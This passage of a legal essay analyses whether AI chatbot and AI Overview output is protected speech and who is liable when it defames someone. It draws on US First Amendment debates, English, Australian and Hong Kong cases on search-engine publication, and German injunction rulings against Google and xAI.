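The argument depends on how developers would respond. The Supreme Court gives advertising less protection partly because businesses will keep advertising even when it is regulated. A claimant could say the same of companies that earn money by answering questions. Volokh and colleagues doubt that this reasoning fits most AI output. Their doubt is reasonable for individual subjects, because a company needs its chatbot to answer questions in general but would lose little by dropping those about a particular senator.

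Salib is less confident about laws aimed at bigoted output, because they single out a viewpoint and American law protects most hateful opinion.

### The user as writer

People also use chatbots to draft and edit their own work. Volokh and colleagues compare this with recording the police in public, which several federal appeals courts have protected because a recording can become part of what someone later says. They would give AI programs the same protection as cameras.

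Salib agrees that the First Amendment covers tools for speaking, but only under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and a law that fits that interest reasonably well. He also argues that a chatbot's text is not the user's speech until the user adopts it. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. The mistake was not his, because he had only asked for a poem. If he had read the poem and posted it online, the words would have become his speech.

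This argument is of little use to an AI company in a libel case. A user who asks a chatbot whether Dr. Vale is a good dentist is not using it to write anything. If a user publishes an accusation that a chatbot drafted, *Sullivan* and *Gertz* already apply to the user as a human speaker. The right to use a tool matters more when a state restricts what AI systems may produce for their users.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

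The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court in Orlando. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The company moved to dismiss, comparing its chatbots' words to other protected media, such as video games. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* describes the dispute over intent. Garcia argued that the company had to show an intention behind the words, which a machine without sentience could not have. The company answered that its characters produced "pure speech", for which a court need not look for an intended message.

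On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Courthouse News quotes her faulting the defendants for not explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" count as speech. She required the company to explain how chatbots were similar to protected media, not just that they were similar, and drew on Barrett's concurrence to ask whether the output was expressive. She left the question open, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", although Courthouse News reported that she had found language models are not speech.

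The judge also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The order was therefore less unfavorable to AI companies than the headlines suggested, because Volokh and colleagues consider the right to receive speech the strongest ground for protection.

*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, urged immediate review and called Conway's approach "unduly narrow and dismissive". AEI objected that Barrett had been writing about algorithms that sort other people's posts, not software that writes its own text. That is true, but her worry about a missing human choice applies at least as well to generated text. A better objection is that Barrett only asked a question, which is a weak reason to withhold protection from ordinary sentences.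 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order and Conway never had to return to the issue.

### Rulings and lawsuits since Garcia

No court appears to have gone further on generated text by December 2026. The closest ruling came that August, when a federal court in San Jose decided a case about social media. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disapproves of the ruling, reports that the court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions to block speech but not its decisions to recommend it. Some state courts have relied on a question that *Moody* left open to reach a similar result about TikTok's recommendations, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication.

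If these rulings survive appeal, claimants will argue that a chatbot also just responds to what each user wants. That is only partly true, because developers train models to follow rules that apply to every user, and the Supreme Court treated such "user-agnostic" judgments as expressive in *Moody*.

Two pending cases may produce a more direct answer. A widow is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her opposition to the company's First Amendment defence. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images of people. Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts, includes one that condemns such software but calls the law far too broad.

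### Claiming the words and disowning them

An AI company would like to argue that a chatbot's text is the company's own speech under the First Amendment, but that someone else provided it under Section 230. For a social media feed, both claims can be true. The Supreme Court wrote in *Moody* that the individual messages may come from third parties, "but the larger offering is the platform's". In *Anderson v. TikTok*, however, the Third Circuit used *Moody* against the platform, reasoning that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not cover them.

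A chatbot company is in a worse position when its model invents a conviction, because no third party supplied the message. If the company argues that its training choices make the sentence its own speech, it also gives the claimant evidence that it created the sentence. It might still make that argument against a public figure such as Starbuck, giving up an immunity that courts may well deny it anyway for a stronger position on actual malice. It would gain very little from the argument against Dr. Vale, who would ordinarily have to prove negligence under state law regardless.

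The company can avoid the contradiction by relying only on its readers' rights, as Conway allowed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes this as puzzling because the company's own role under the First Amendment is unclear if it is not the listener and does not claim to be the publisher. The company might compare itself to a bookseller, who can challenge a ban on behalf of customers without having written the books. But a person libelled in a book can usually sue its author, while a chatbot's invented accusation has no author outside the company.

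Libel claimants face a milder version of the problem if they argue that chatbot output is not speech, because they must also show that the company published a statement of fact. Garcia could make that argument because her claims did not depend on the output being a statement. A libel claimant can still consistently argue that the statement has no constitutional protection. Defamation depends on what readers understood and who communicated it to them, while First Amendment protection depends on whose freedom a judgment would restrict.

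## What happens in common-law countries where defamation needs no proof of fault?

In England, Australia and Canada, which never adopted the rule in *Sullivan*, a claimant traditionally has to prove only that the defendant published defamatory words about them. Judges presume the words are false, so a defendant who says they are true must prove it, and an honest mistake is no excuse.

Two English newspaper cases show how far liability without fault extends, and both involve errors like those AI systems make. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden, Artemus Jones, enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had made him up. A barrister named Artemus Jones sued, and in *Hulton v Jones* (1910) the House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750. In *Newstead v London Express* (1939), a newspaper had reported the bigamy of a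 Harold Newstead of Camberwell, and another Harold Newstead of Camberwell sued. The Court of Appeal held that it was no defence that the report was true of somebody else, a ruling that would have counted against Microsoft in Jeffery Battle's case.

In Georgia, Judge Cason rejected one of Mark Walters's arguments because it would have made OpenAI strictly liable. A court in London or Melbourne would not have rejected it for that reason. England, Australia and Canada now have a defence for publications in the public interest, which makes the defendant's care relevant, but the defendant has to prove it. In England the publisher must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, and in Canada it must have tried diligently to verify the allegation. An AI company would struggle to prove either about a sentence that none of its staff had considered. It would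 do better to argue that it did not publish the sentence, or that it deserves the protection the law gives to those who merely distribute other people's words.

### Can an automated system publish?

Courts first faced this question in cases about search engines. Metropolitan International Schools, formerly called Scheidegger, sold game design courses under the name Train2Game. Users of an American web forum called the courses a fraud, and Google searches for "Train2Game" showed the line "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger". The company sued the forum and Google.

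Eady (2009), a High Court judge in London, ruled in *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation* that Google was not a publisher at all. His test was "knowing involvement in the process of publication of the relevant words". Google's software had crawled the forum, indexed it and produced the snippet without any employee taking part, and Google did not choose what people searched for. He contrasted Google with the compilers of a library catalogue, who may be liable if they quote a book's allegation of corruption because they chose the wording, whereas nobody at Google had chosen the snippet's wording. A complaint did not make Google a publisher either, since it could block particular web addresses but had no simple way to keep the words from reappearing.

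Read literally, this test would protect every chatbot company, even after notice, because no employee takes part when a model writes an answer. But Eady also accepted that a defendant can be responsible for what it publishes without knowing the contents if it has assumed "general responsibility" for them, as an editor does. He quoted an 1899 case in which Lord Morris said that a printer who intends to publish cannot plead ignorance of the contents. A company that sells answers under its own brand is more like that printer than like a telephone company, which was the comparison Google preferred. Eady also noted that the schools could sue the forum and had already won a default judgment against it. Dr. Vale has no other source to sue if the model invented her conviction.

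Eady's ruling about complaints also looks weaker now. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal thought that Google might become a publisher of comments on a blog it hosted once it knew of the comments. In *Defaming by Suggestion*, Cheung, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that Google has far more control over its search results than Eady supposed, and that he might have decided differently if he had known this.

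Australian judges disagreed for several years. In *Trkulja v Google* (2012), a judge in Victoria upheld a jury's verdict that Google was a publisher, because its search engine had worked exactly as Google intended. In *Bleyer v Google* (2014), a judge in New South Wales followed Eady, reasoning that the only human contribution was the algorithm.

Janice Duffy won her South Australian defamation case against Google at both trial and appeal. Searches for her name led to pages on an American complaints site that accused her of stalking psychics. According to WILMap's *Supreme Court of South Australia, Google Inc v Duffy*, the court held Google liable for links to the pages, snippets from them and autocomplete suggestions. Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, Australia*, reports that the appeal judges all agreed about publication and divided only over the defence of qualified privilege. According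 to Clayton Utz's *Defamatory Google search results make it liable once again*, they held that Duffy did not have to prove Google knew what its results contained, because Google's conduct was the substantial cause of the results appearing on the screen.

The trial judge in *Duffy* also answered Eady's point about human input. As the law firm DWW explains, he reasoned that once Google's staff had received a complaint, the text stayed up because of what people did or failed to do. CYRILLA's *Google Inc. v. Duffy* describes Google as having designed the program that "authored" the snippets. That word fits a language model much better than it fits software that cut sentences out of other people's pages. A company that publishes by designing the snippet software surely also publishes by designing a language model.

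In 2021 a majority of Australia's highest court confirmed in *Fairfax Media v Voller* that anyone who voluntarily takes part in communicating defamatory matter is a publisher, whatever they know or intend. News companies had posted stories on their Facebook pages, where members of the public left defamatory comments about Dylan Voller, a former inmate of a youth prison. The companies said they had not meant to publish the comments, but they had taken part by inviting comments and providing a place for them. A company that runs a chatbot does more than that, because it also supplies the words.

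A year later the same court limited this liability in *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022). George Defteros, a Melbourne criminal lawyer, had represented people involved in the city's gangland wars. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to murder in 2004 and dropped the charges in 2005. A Google search for his name still produced a link to a 2004 newspaper article, "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The trial judge awarded him $40,000, but the High Court of Australia reversed the award by five votes to two. Chief Justice Susan Kiefel and Justice Jacqueline Gleeson wrote that a search result is "fundamentally a reference to something, somewhere else". They compared Google with a person who gives directions to a shop that sells a libellous magazine. The dissenters thought that Google took part in publishing the article because its search engine sent readers there, as its designers intended.

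*Defteros* gives a chatbot company little protection, because the majority expressly excluded from its ruling search results that are themselves defamatory. If a user asks about Dr. Vale and the chatbot only lists links, the company has not published the linked pages. But if the chatbot writes that she was convicted of fraud, its answer contains the accusation and falls outside the ruling.

A chatbot's sentence that recommends a link, such as "For the troubling truth about Dr. Vale, read this article," falls somewhere between the two. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Crookes v Newton* (2011) that a bare hyperlink is only a reference, but two of its judges would have found publication where the surrounding text endorses the linked content. In *Defteros*, Justice Stephen Gageler made a similar exception for text that entices readers to follow the link. He cited a Victorian-era case in which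 the court treated a man as a publisher for sitting and pointing at a libellous placard, although the words were not his.

The case closest to generated text came from Hong Kong. Albert Yeung, a businessman who managed film and pop stars, found that Google's autocomplete linked his name to triads, the city's organised crime gangs. Google said it only reflected what other people had searched for. In August 2014 Deputy Judge Marlene Ng let him pursue the case, following a local precedent that treats anyone who intentionally helps convey the words as a publisher. When she explained her reasons again that October, in *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (Ng, 2014), she wrote that Google did more than pass on old searches. Its algorithms measured their popularity, combined them with material from the web and reconstituted the result as a few suggested words.

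Ng decided only that Yeung had a good arguable case, and she gave Google permission to appeal because courts around the common-law world disagreed. Her reasoning would apply more strongly to a language model, which recombines far more text far more thoroughly. It also contradicts the American argument that Section 230 covers chatbots because their answers derive from other people's writing, since under her reasoning a company becomes a publisher by turning that writing into something new.

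### Innocent dissemination

Such a broad idea of publication would make a newsagent liable for every libel in the newspapers it sells. Victorian judges avoided that result with the defence of innocent dissemination. Under the test from *Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900), distributors must prove that they did not know of the libel, that nothing should have led them to suspect it, and that their ignorance was not due to negligence. Mudie's failed the test because it had overlooked the publisher's request to return copies of the book and employed nobody to check books for libels.

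The defence protects search engines until they are notified of defamatory material and have had time to remove it. The court in *Duffy* treated Google as a secondary publisher because it could not practically review results before they appeared, so it became liable only after the plaintiff complained. In *Defteros*, the lower courts allowed Google seven days to act after notice. MSI Global, a network of law and accounting firms, notes that the defendant has to prove the defence and loses it after specific notice. If the same rule applied to chatbots, Dr. Vale could not recover for the first false answer, but she would have a strong claim if the chatbot repeated it after she complained. She would not have to prove what anyone at the company thought of her complaint.

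The defence is only for secondary publishers, and it is doubtful that a company whose own model composed the text is one. Hong Kong's highest court classes a publisher as primary if it knows, or can easily find out, what it is publishing and has a realistic ability to control it. An AI company could argue that it is secondary under this test, since nobody can read millions of answers before they go out. But in *Emmens v Pottle* (1885), the case that established the defence, Lord Esher also relied on the fact that the newsagents "did not compose the libel". For more than a century, whoever composed a libel knew what it said, but a chatbot company composes text without knowing what it says. A court will therefore have to decide whether the company's lack of knowledge matters more than its having composed the text.

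Whether the defendant composed the words seems the better test. The defence makes sense for newsagents partly because the victim can sue the newspaper instead, and because newspapers could hardly reach readers if every carrier had to read them first. Neither reason applies to a sentence generated by a company's own software. Chief Justice Chris Kourakis wrote in *Duffy* that the head of an enterprise that creates words and then disseminates them takes a primary part in publishing them, and OpenAI fits that description rather well.

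The statutes favour the same answer. England's Defamation Act 1996 limits its version of the defence to defendants who are not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement. Eady doubted that Google could qualify if, contrary to his ruling, it had published the snippet. Australia's uniform defamation laws deny the defence to the statement's author, originator or first distributor. A company might argue that software cannot be an author and that the user's prompt originated the answer. The second argument is plausible if the user supplied the lie, but not if the user only asked whether Dr. Vale was a good dentist.

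A company that qualified as a secondary publisher might still have its own disclaimers used against it. The newsagents in *Emmens* won because a jury found that they had no reason to think the paper was likely to contain a libel. If Walters had sued in Melbourne, he could have cited the warnings that helped OpenAI win in Georgia as evidence that the company did have such a reason. OpenAI would reply that knowing of a general risk isn't enough, since every newsagent knows that newspapers sometimes libel people.

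Cheung thinks Google should be treated as neither a primary nor a secondary publisher of autocomplete suggestions. Treating it as a primary publisher might force it to withdraw the feature, while treating it as a secondary one would understate its part in producing the suggestions. She would make Google liable once it has received a substantiated complaint. That compromise is less attractive for chatbots, because autocomplete shows a few words that usually have a source, whereas a chatbot can write a full and detailed account of a crime that never happened.

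### Serious harm and Australia's new rules

England and most of Australia now screen out weak claims by requiring serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Under England's Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, such harm. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that claimants must prove this from the facts, including who read the words and how they reacted, and cannot rely on how bad the words sound. Most Australian states adopted a similar requirement in 2021. Canada has no general equivalent.

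An AI company keeps this protection even if its own model wrote the text, because the threshold concerns the effect of the words, not their source. Walters would probably have lost in London on this point alone, because the only person who read the story checked it and learned within hours that it was false. Dr. Vale's case is uncertain because one cancelled appointment is not much harm, but a single reader can be enough if that reader is, for example, an employer. A business in England must show serious financial loss, which Wolf River's cancelled contracts might establish. In Australia, Wolf River probably could not sue, because companies with ten or more employees generally cannot sue for defamation.

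A claim can also fail because too few people read the words. The judge in *Bleyer* halted the case partly because the claimant could identify only three readers, so a trial would have cost far too much for what was at stake. In Yeung's case, the only people known to have seen the suggestions were those his own side had asked to run the searches. Ng still thought a court could infer that others had seen them, because Yeung was famous and people often search for celebrities.

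Australian governments have also written two special rules for online intermediaries, which New South Wales, Victoria and others brought into force in 2024. One exempts search engines from liability for ordinary results, meaning those that identify a web page by its title, its link, or an extract or image from it. The other gives services such as forums and social networks a new defence. To use it, a service must provide an accessible way to complain and, after a complaint, take reasonable steps within seven days to prevent access to the material. These rules soften *Voller* and remove much of the effect of *Duffy*.

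An AI company probably loses both protections when its system composes the words. The defence is not available to an author or originator, and the exemption covers extracts, not newly written summaries. When someone in Sydney searches for Dr. Vale, Google may therefore be exempt for the ten links but not for the AI Overview above them.

### Brian Hood and Ashley MacIsaac

Two people with strong facts began disputes of this kind against AI companies but dropped them before any court ruled. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, had years earlier exposed bribery at a banknote company owned by Australia's central bank. ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits and said he had gone to prison. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal complaint that Australian claimants must make before they sue. It gave the company 28 days to put matters right.

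In Victoria, Hood had to show only publication, a defamatory meaning and serious harm, whereas in the United States he would have had to prove actual malice because he was an elected official. Serious harm might have been hard to prove, because the people who knew him best knew that he was the whistleblower. He never sued, and he dropped the matter in early 2024, after a later version of ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story.

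Late that year, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "Brian Hood". Google had told Eady that a search engine could not block a subject under every possible phrasing of a question, but OpenAI evidently could do this with ChatGPT. However, the filter also blocked true accounts of how Hood exposed the bribery, and answers about other people with his name. American judges had worried that strict liability would suppress true statements in this way, although OpenAI had only received a letter.

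Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, had clearer evidence of harm than Walters because someone had believed what an AI wrote about him, acted on it and could testify to that in court. In December 2025 he said that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an indigenous community north of Halifax, had confronted him with a Google AI Overview and cancelled his concert. According to CKOM, his lawsuit, filed in Ontario in February 2026, alleged that the overview listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. The overview also said he was on the national sex offender registry, which MacIsaac says is false. The First Nation later publicly apologised to him.

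MacIsaac sought $1.5 million. He blamed the overview's "defective design" and said Google should have known that the overview could give untrue information. Canadian defamation law did not require him to prove either point, but both would have helped him answer a defence of innocent dissemination. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that MacIsaac discontinued the case on 29 July 2026. The notice gave no reason, and neither he nor Google would explain it. They may have settled, or he may simply have decided not to continue.

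A claimant who wins abroad may still have trouble collecting. Under the federal SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts will not enforce a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. A company can also object under the Act that Section 230 would have protected it. A mayor like Hood who won without proving actual malice would probably have to collect from the company's assets outside the United States. Google has many such assets, but a smaller AI company with no foreign offices could perhaps ignore the judgment.

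## Why have German courts treated AI answers as the company's own statements?

Many people defamed by a chatbot care more about stopping the false statement than about getting money, and German law makes an order to stop much easier to get than compensation. Section 1004 of the Civil Code lets owners demand that others stop interfering with their property. Courts apply it by analogy to other rights that section 823 protects, including the right of personality, which covers reputation. Companies and associations have a version of that right too. To get an order, a claimant must show an unlawful violation and a risk that it will happen again, but doesn't have to show that anyone knew about the violation or was careless.

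Damages under Section 823 do require fault, meaning intent or negligence, so a German claimant who wants money has much the same problem as an American one. Headlines saying that a German court has held an AI company "liable" can mislead, because German lawyers use the same word for a duty to stop and a duty to pay damages.

One violation is normally enough to establish a risk of repetition. Deleting the text does not remove that risk; the defendant has to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statement reappears. If it refuses, a court can issue an injunction and threaten a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts impose the fine only if the defendant was at fault for the breach.

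If a chatbot falsely told a patient in Munich that Dr. Vale had been convicted of fraud, Dr. Vale could seek a court order against the company without proving what anyone there knew or failed to do. The company would have to prove that the conviction was real, because German courts place that burden on whoever asserts damaging facts. But Dr. Vale would first have to show that the company was legally responsible for the chatbot's statement.

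### Direct and indirect infringers

Whether an AI answer counts as the company's own statement depends on the distinction between direct and indirect infringers, which Munich Regional Court I sets out in LG München I (2026), the most detailed of the German rulings discussed here. A direct infringer causes the violation by its own conduct, while an indirect infringer willingly contributes to someone else's violation that it had the legal power to prevent. Courts order an indirect infringer to stop only if it neglected a duty to check, and for a search engine that duty normally begins when it receives a notice. A direct infringer is liable from the first false statement onward.

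A company can also become a direct infringer by adopting another person's words. The test is whether a reasonable average user, looking at the whole presentation, would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for the content. Courts are supposed to be cautious about reaching that conclusion.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has applied these ideas to Google twice. In 2013 (case VI ZR 269/12), a company that sold food supplements and its founder complained that autocomplete suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after the founder's name. The court held that Google was responsible in principle for the suggestions as its own content, because its program had processed users' earlier searches and formed the combinations rather than just passing information along. But the court saw the complaint as mainly about a failure to prevent harm, and required Google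 to do only what was possible and reasonable. Google normally had to act only once it learned of a possible violation.

The 2018 case (VI ZR 489/16) was about ordinary search results that linked to insults on other people's websites. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a general duty to check every page would threaten the existence of search engines. The operator of a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it cannot investigate whether what they wrote is true. It therefore only has to act after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

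The autocomplete ruling is a less helpful precedent for anyone suing over an AI answer, because the court called the suggestions Google's own but still held Google liable only after it had been notified. Even if a judge decides that a chatbot's sentence is the company's own statement, the judge must still decide whether the company is liable for it before anyone has complained.

### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

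The claimants in Munich were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to the shop's name. On 20 January 2026, the suggested search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The text linked the publishers to two other businesses and to subscription traps, in which customers sign up without realising they must pay. According to the text, the firm often changed its name to cover its tracks. The overview also included advice, such as objecting to debt collectors by registered letter and seeing a specialist lawyer.

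Six days later the same search produced a different text with a similar accusation, this time about unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed telephone calls. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. Google's software seems to have combined information about companies with similar names, much as Bing's did with the two men called Battle.

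On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter demanding an undertaking, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a largely similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business, but Google never signed the undertaking.

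Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer, because its search engine only displayed other people's information automatically. It said the notices had not revealed any obvious violation. It also submitted reviews in which customers complained about paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified reminders and poor service.

### The court's reasoning

The judges held on 28 May that the overviews were Google's own statements. They first considered the form of the text. Google's software had answered the question in its own words, beginning with that "Yes", rather than just listing links and extracts. It had organised the answer into a summary, a list of warning signs and recommendations that none of the linked pages contained.

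This alone would be weak support, since any summary uses new words and some structure. The court gave more weight to the answer's content. The answer connected the publishers with the two other businesses and accused them of changing names, but none of the linked pages made either claim.

The court attributed the claims to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over the algorithms. It added in passing that Google was also the provider under the EU's AI Act. The judges also refused Google the EU's hosting exemption because a company that composes content does more than store it for users.

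The judges then explained why the Federal Court's rulings did not help Google. A search engine cannot ask millions of website owners whether their pages are true, but Google can compare its own overview with the pages it used, without contacting anyone. People could manage without overviews, however convenient, because links already make the mass of online information usable. Unlike autocomplete, which helps a user phrase a question, an overview supplies an answer.

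The judges also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, as it does with links, victims might have nobody to sue over a falsehood that takes some investigation to expose. The website owners never made the statement, and Google would have no duty to remove it. Eugene Volokh made a similar objection to immunity under Section 230. The judges' argument is a good reason to make Google investigate every substantiated complaint, even when the violation isn't obvious, but it doesn't support the court's further conclusion that Google is liable before it receives one.

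The court left that question open. It wrote that one might consider requiring a company to check a particular statement only after a notice, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had sent notices by email and through the form. Even after those notices, Google had not compared the overview with its sources. A higher court could therefore agree that an AI answer is the company's own statement and still give the company one chance to correct it. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of recent rulings, suggests that the duty to check after a notice may matter more to search engines than whether the answers count as their own statements.

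Google's lawyers argued in court that users know they cannot blindly trust AI and can check the links. The judges answered that a speaker is still responsible even if a reader could have discovered the truth by further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that people read without buying the paper and to website teasers, as long as the short text makes a complete statement by itself. The AI overview made a complete statement and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

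This is nearly the opposite of Judge Cason's approach in *Walters*, although Frederick Riehl had much more reason to doubt the answer than someone who looks up a shop. The Munich judges' remark about missing hints suggests that a prominent warning might help a defendant there, but probably not much, given what they said about further research.

The publishers' case was also easier to prove than the American ones. They relied on two emails with copies of the overviews and a printout of a results page, and the court did not ask them to find a customer who had read the text.

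### Complaints that customers really had made

The order forbids Google to repeat not only invented claims but also claims that the publishers demanded money from customers who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content and ignored letters. Google said that customers had made complaints of this kind on review sites. LG München I held that Google had formulated its own statements from the reviews and so had to prove them true. The court found that a few anonymous reviews were not sufficient proof, and that Google had not shown that it or its software had checked them in any way.

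This part of the ruling is much broader than the part about invented connections. Under the American *Roommates.com* test, a company that accurately summarises a patient's review of Dr. Vale should probably keep its immunity, but under the Munich ruling's reasoning it would have to prove that the patient was right. The gap in protection is a weaker justification here, since Dr. Vale could pursue the patient or at least ask the review site to investigate.

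The publishers lost on two statements. One was that they worked with a particular debt collection firm. The court did not think this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers' sworn statement did not address it. The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. The judges said this sentence appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. That looks like a mistake, because the overview of 20 January, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning readers about a scheme that does this, in almost the same words.

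### Can software have a protected opinion?

German law protects opinions more than facts, because the constitution guarantees the freedom to express an opinion whether or not it is sensible. The court classified "known for dubious business practices" as mainly an opinion because "dubious" is a judgement, which helped Google at first. The court therefore had to weigh the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression, which Google could in principle invoke even as a foreign company.

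Google lost for two reasons. First, the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. The judges considered the overview mainly a business activity and only secondarily, if at all, an attempt to take part in public debate. Second, the opinion rested on a false factual claim, the supposed connection with the other businesses, and such opinions deserve less protection.

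The argument about conviction resembles Peter Salib's view that nobody speaks through a language model. But the Munich court did not go as far as Salib, because it gave Google's interest less weight without excluding it. In this case, the false factual basis would probably have been enough on its own. It is still uncertain how a court would weigh the interests when software draws a harsh conclusion from true facts. The judges also weighed only Google's interests and not those of people searching for information, which are central to the American argument for protecting AI output.

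TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that the order is provisional and that a court can review the matter in main proceedings. In June Google said it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital. No court appears to have decided an appeal by December 2026.

### Grok and the company register

A court in Hamburg had already ordered an AI company to stop spreading a false statement, but gave much less explanation. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own account on X and replies there in public. On 6 August 2025 it answered a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that, according to the post, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

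On 23 September 2025, less than seven weeks after the post, the court prohibited the statement (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI, as operator of the account, was responsible for what the AI wrote there, and had "in any case" adopted the statements by presenting them on the account. The court reasoned that users would not discount the post just because software had written it, since Grok itself described its statements as based on facts.

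The order has limits as a precedent. xAI had the burden of proving the claim true and submitted nothing on the point, so nobody tested Campact's account of its funding. The idea of adoption is also an odd fit, because courts developed it for companies that make somebody else's words their own, and nobody else had written Grok's post. The Munich approach, which treats the text as the company's own from the start, fits better. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* treats the Hamburg order as an ordinary application of German press law, which seems right.

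In 2024, a court in Kiel ruled on a case involving simpler software. A portal that automatically compiled information from public company registers had wrongly announced that a business faced deletion for lack of assets. The operator blamed an automatic matching error that involved no human action. The court still treated the operator as a direct infringer because it had chosen to let software answer its users' queries. The *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024* lists the case under a portal operator's liability for "incorrectly programmed AI", but the software matched records rather than writing prose. A programmer can usually find and repair a matching error, whereas a developer may be unable to say why a language model connected two companies. Still, the Kiel court's main point, that a company's publications remain its own when software replaces its staff, applies to both.

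### Why Google won in Frankfurt and Berlin

The Frankfurt case began with an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to the overview, surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside. In fact, they loosen the ligaments that hold it in place. A group of doctors argued that the error would scare off patients. They sued under competition law rather than for damage to their reputation. Competition law forbids a dominant company to obstruct other businesses unreasonably.

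The surgeons lost their lawsuit over Google's AI Overview on 10 September 2025. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* quotes the court's finding that the text was "ultimately not false", because the next lines correctly explained the loosening of the ligaments. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes the statement as false but not serious enough, in context, to justify an injunction. According to both articles, a truly false overview could amount to unreasonable obstruction.

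The two reports also differ on whether the court decided if the text was Google's own statement. heise says that the court left the question open, while PPC Land says that it rejected Google's description of overviews as merely other people's information. In the quotations in PPC Land, the judges doubted that Google lacked influence over the text, but they could well have done so without deciding the point, since the doctors had lost anyway.

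The clearest disagreement with the Munich judgment came four days later, in LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026). A company in a perfume group had sued over Google's AI Overviews and its AI Mode, a chat-like version of search. When users asked for "Duftzwillinge", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones, the software named imitations of the group's brands and linked to sellers. The company claimed trademark infringement and unfair competition, and lost on both.

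The Berlin judges, by contrast, thought a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They held that this would be true even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. They also found that Google did not steer the content, because the result depended only on which published information matched the query.

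The outcomes differed largely because the claimants invoked different laws. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google does not do so merely by selling trademarks as advertising keywords. Google could therefore have written all the text about imitation perfumes without infringing the perfume company's trademark. But a company violates a personality right if it makes or spreads a damaging falsehood. The perfume company also gave up what might have been its best argument by stressing that it was not complaining about any failure to act after a notice.

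The facts also differed, because other websites had compared the imitations with the famous brands and the software was repeating what they had published. In the Munich case, no website had connected the publishers with the other businesses.

But the two courts' reasoning conflicts, and on the important points Munich's is more convincing. Berlin said the result depends only on what others have published, which cannot be true when the system invents a connection. The courts also seem to mean different things by control. Berlin emphasised that Google doesn't choose the individual sentence, while Munich emphasised that Google designs and runs the system that produces it. If a company could escape responsibility by not choosing its sentences, it would have a reason never to look at them. Neither court cited a survey of what the average user believes, and either could be right about some users.

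Neither ruling binds other courts, and the conflict may last for some time. In Germany, appeals over preliminary injunctions end at the higher regional courts, so the Federal Court of Justice can rule on AI answers only if someone brings ordinary proceedings. Claimants who already have an injunction may see little reason to pay for further proceedings.

### Does this make summarising too risky?

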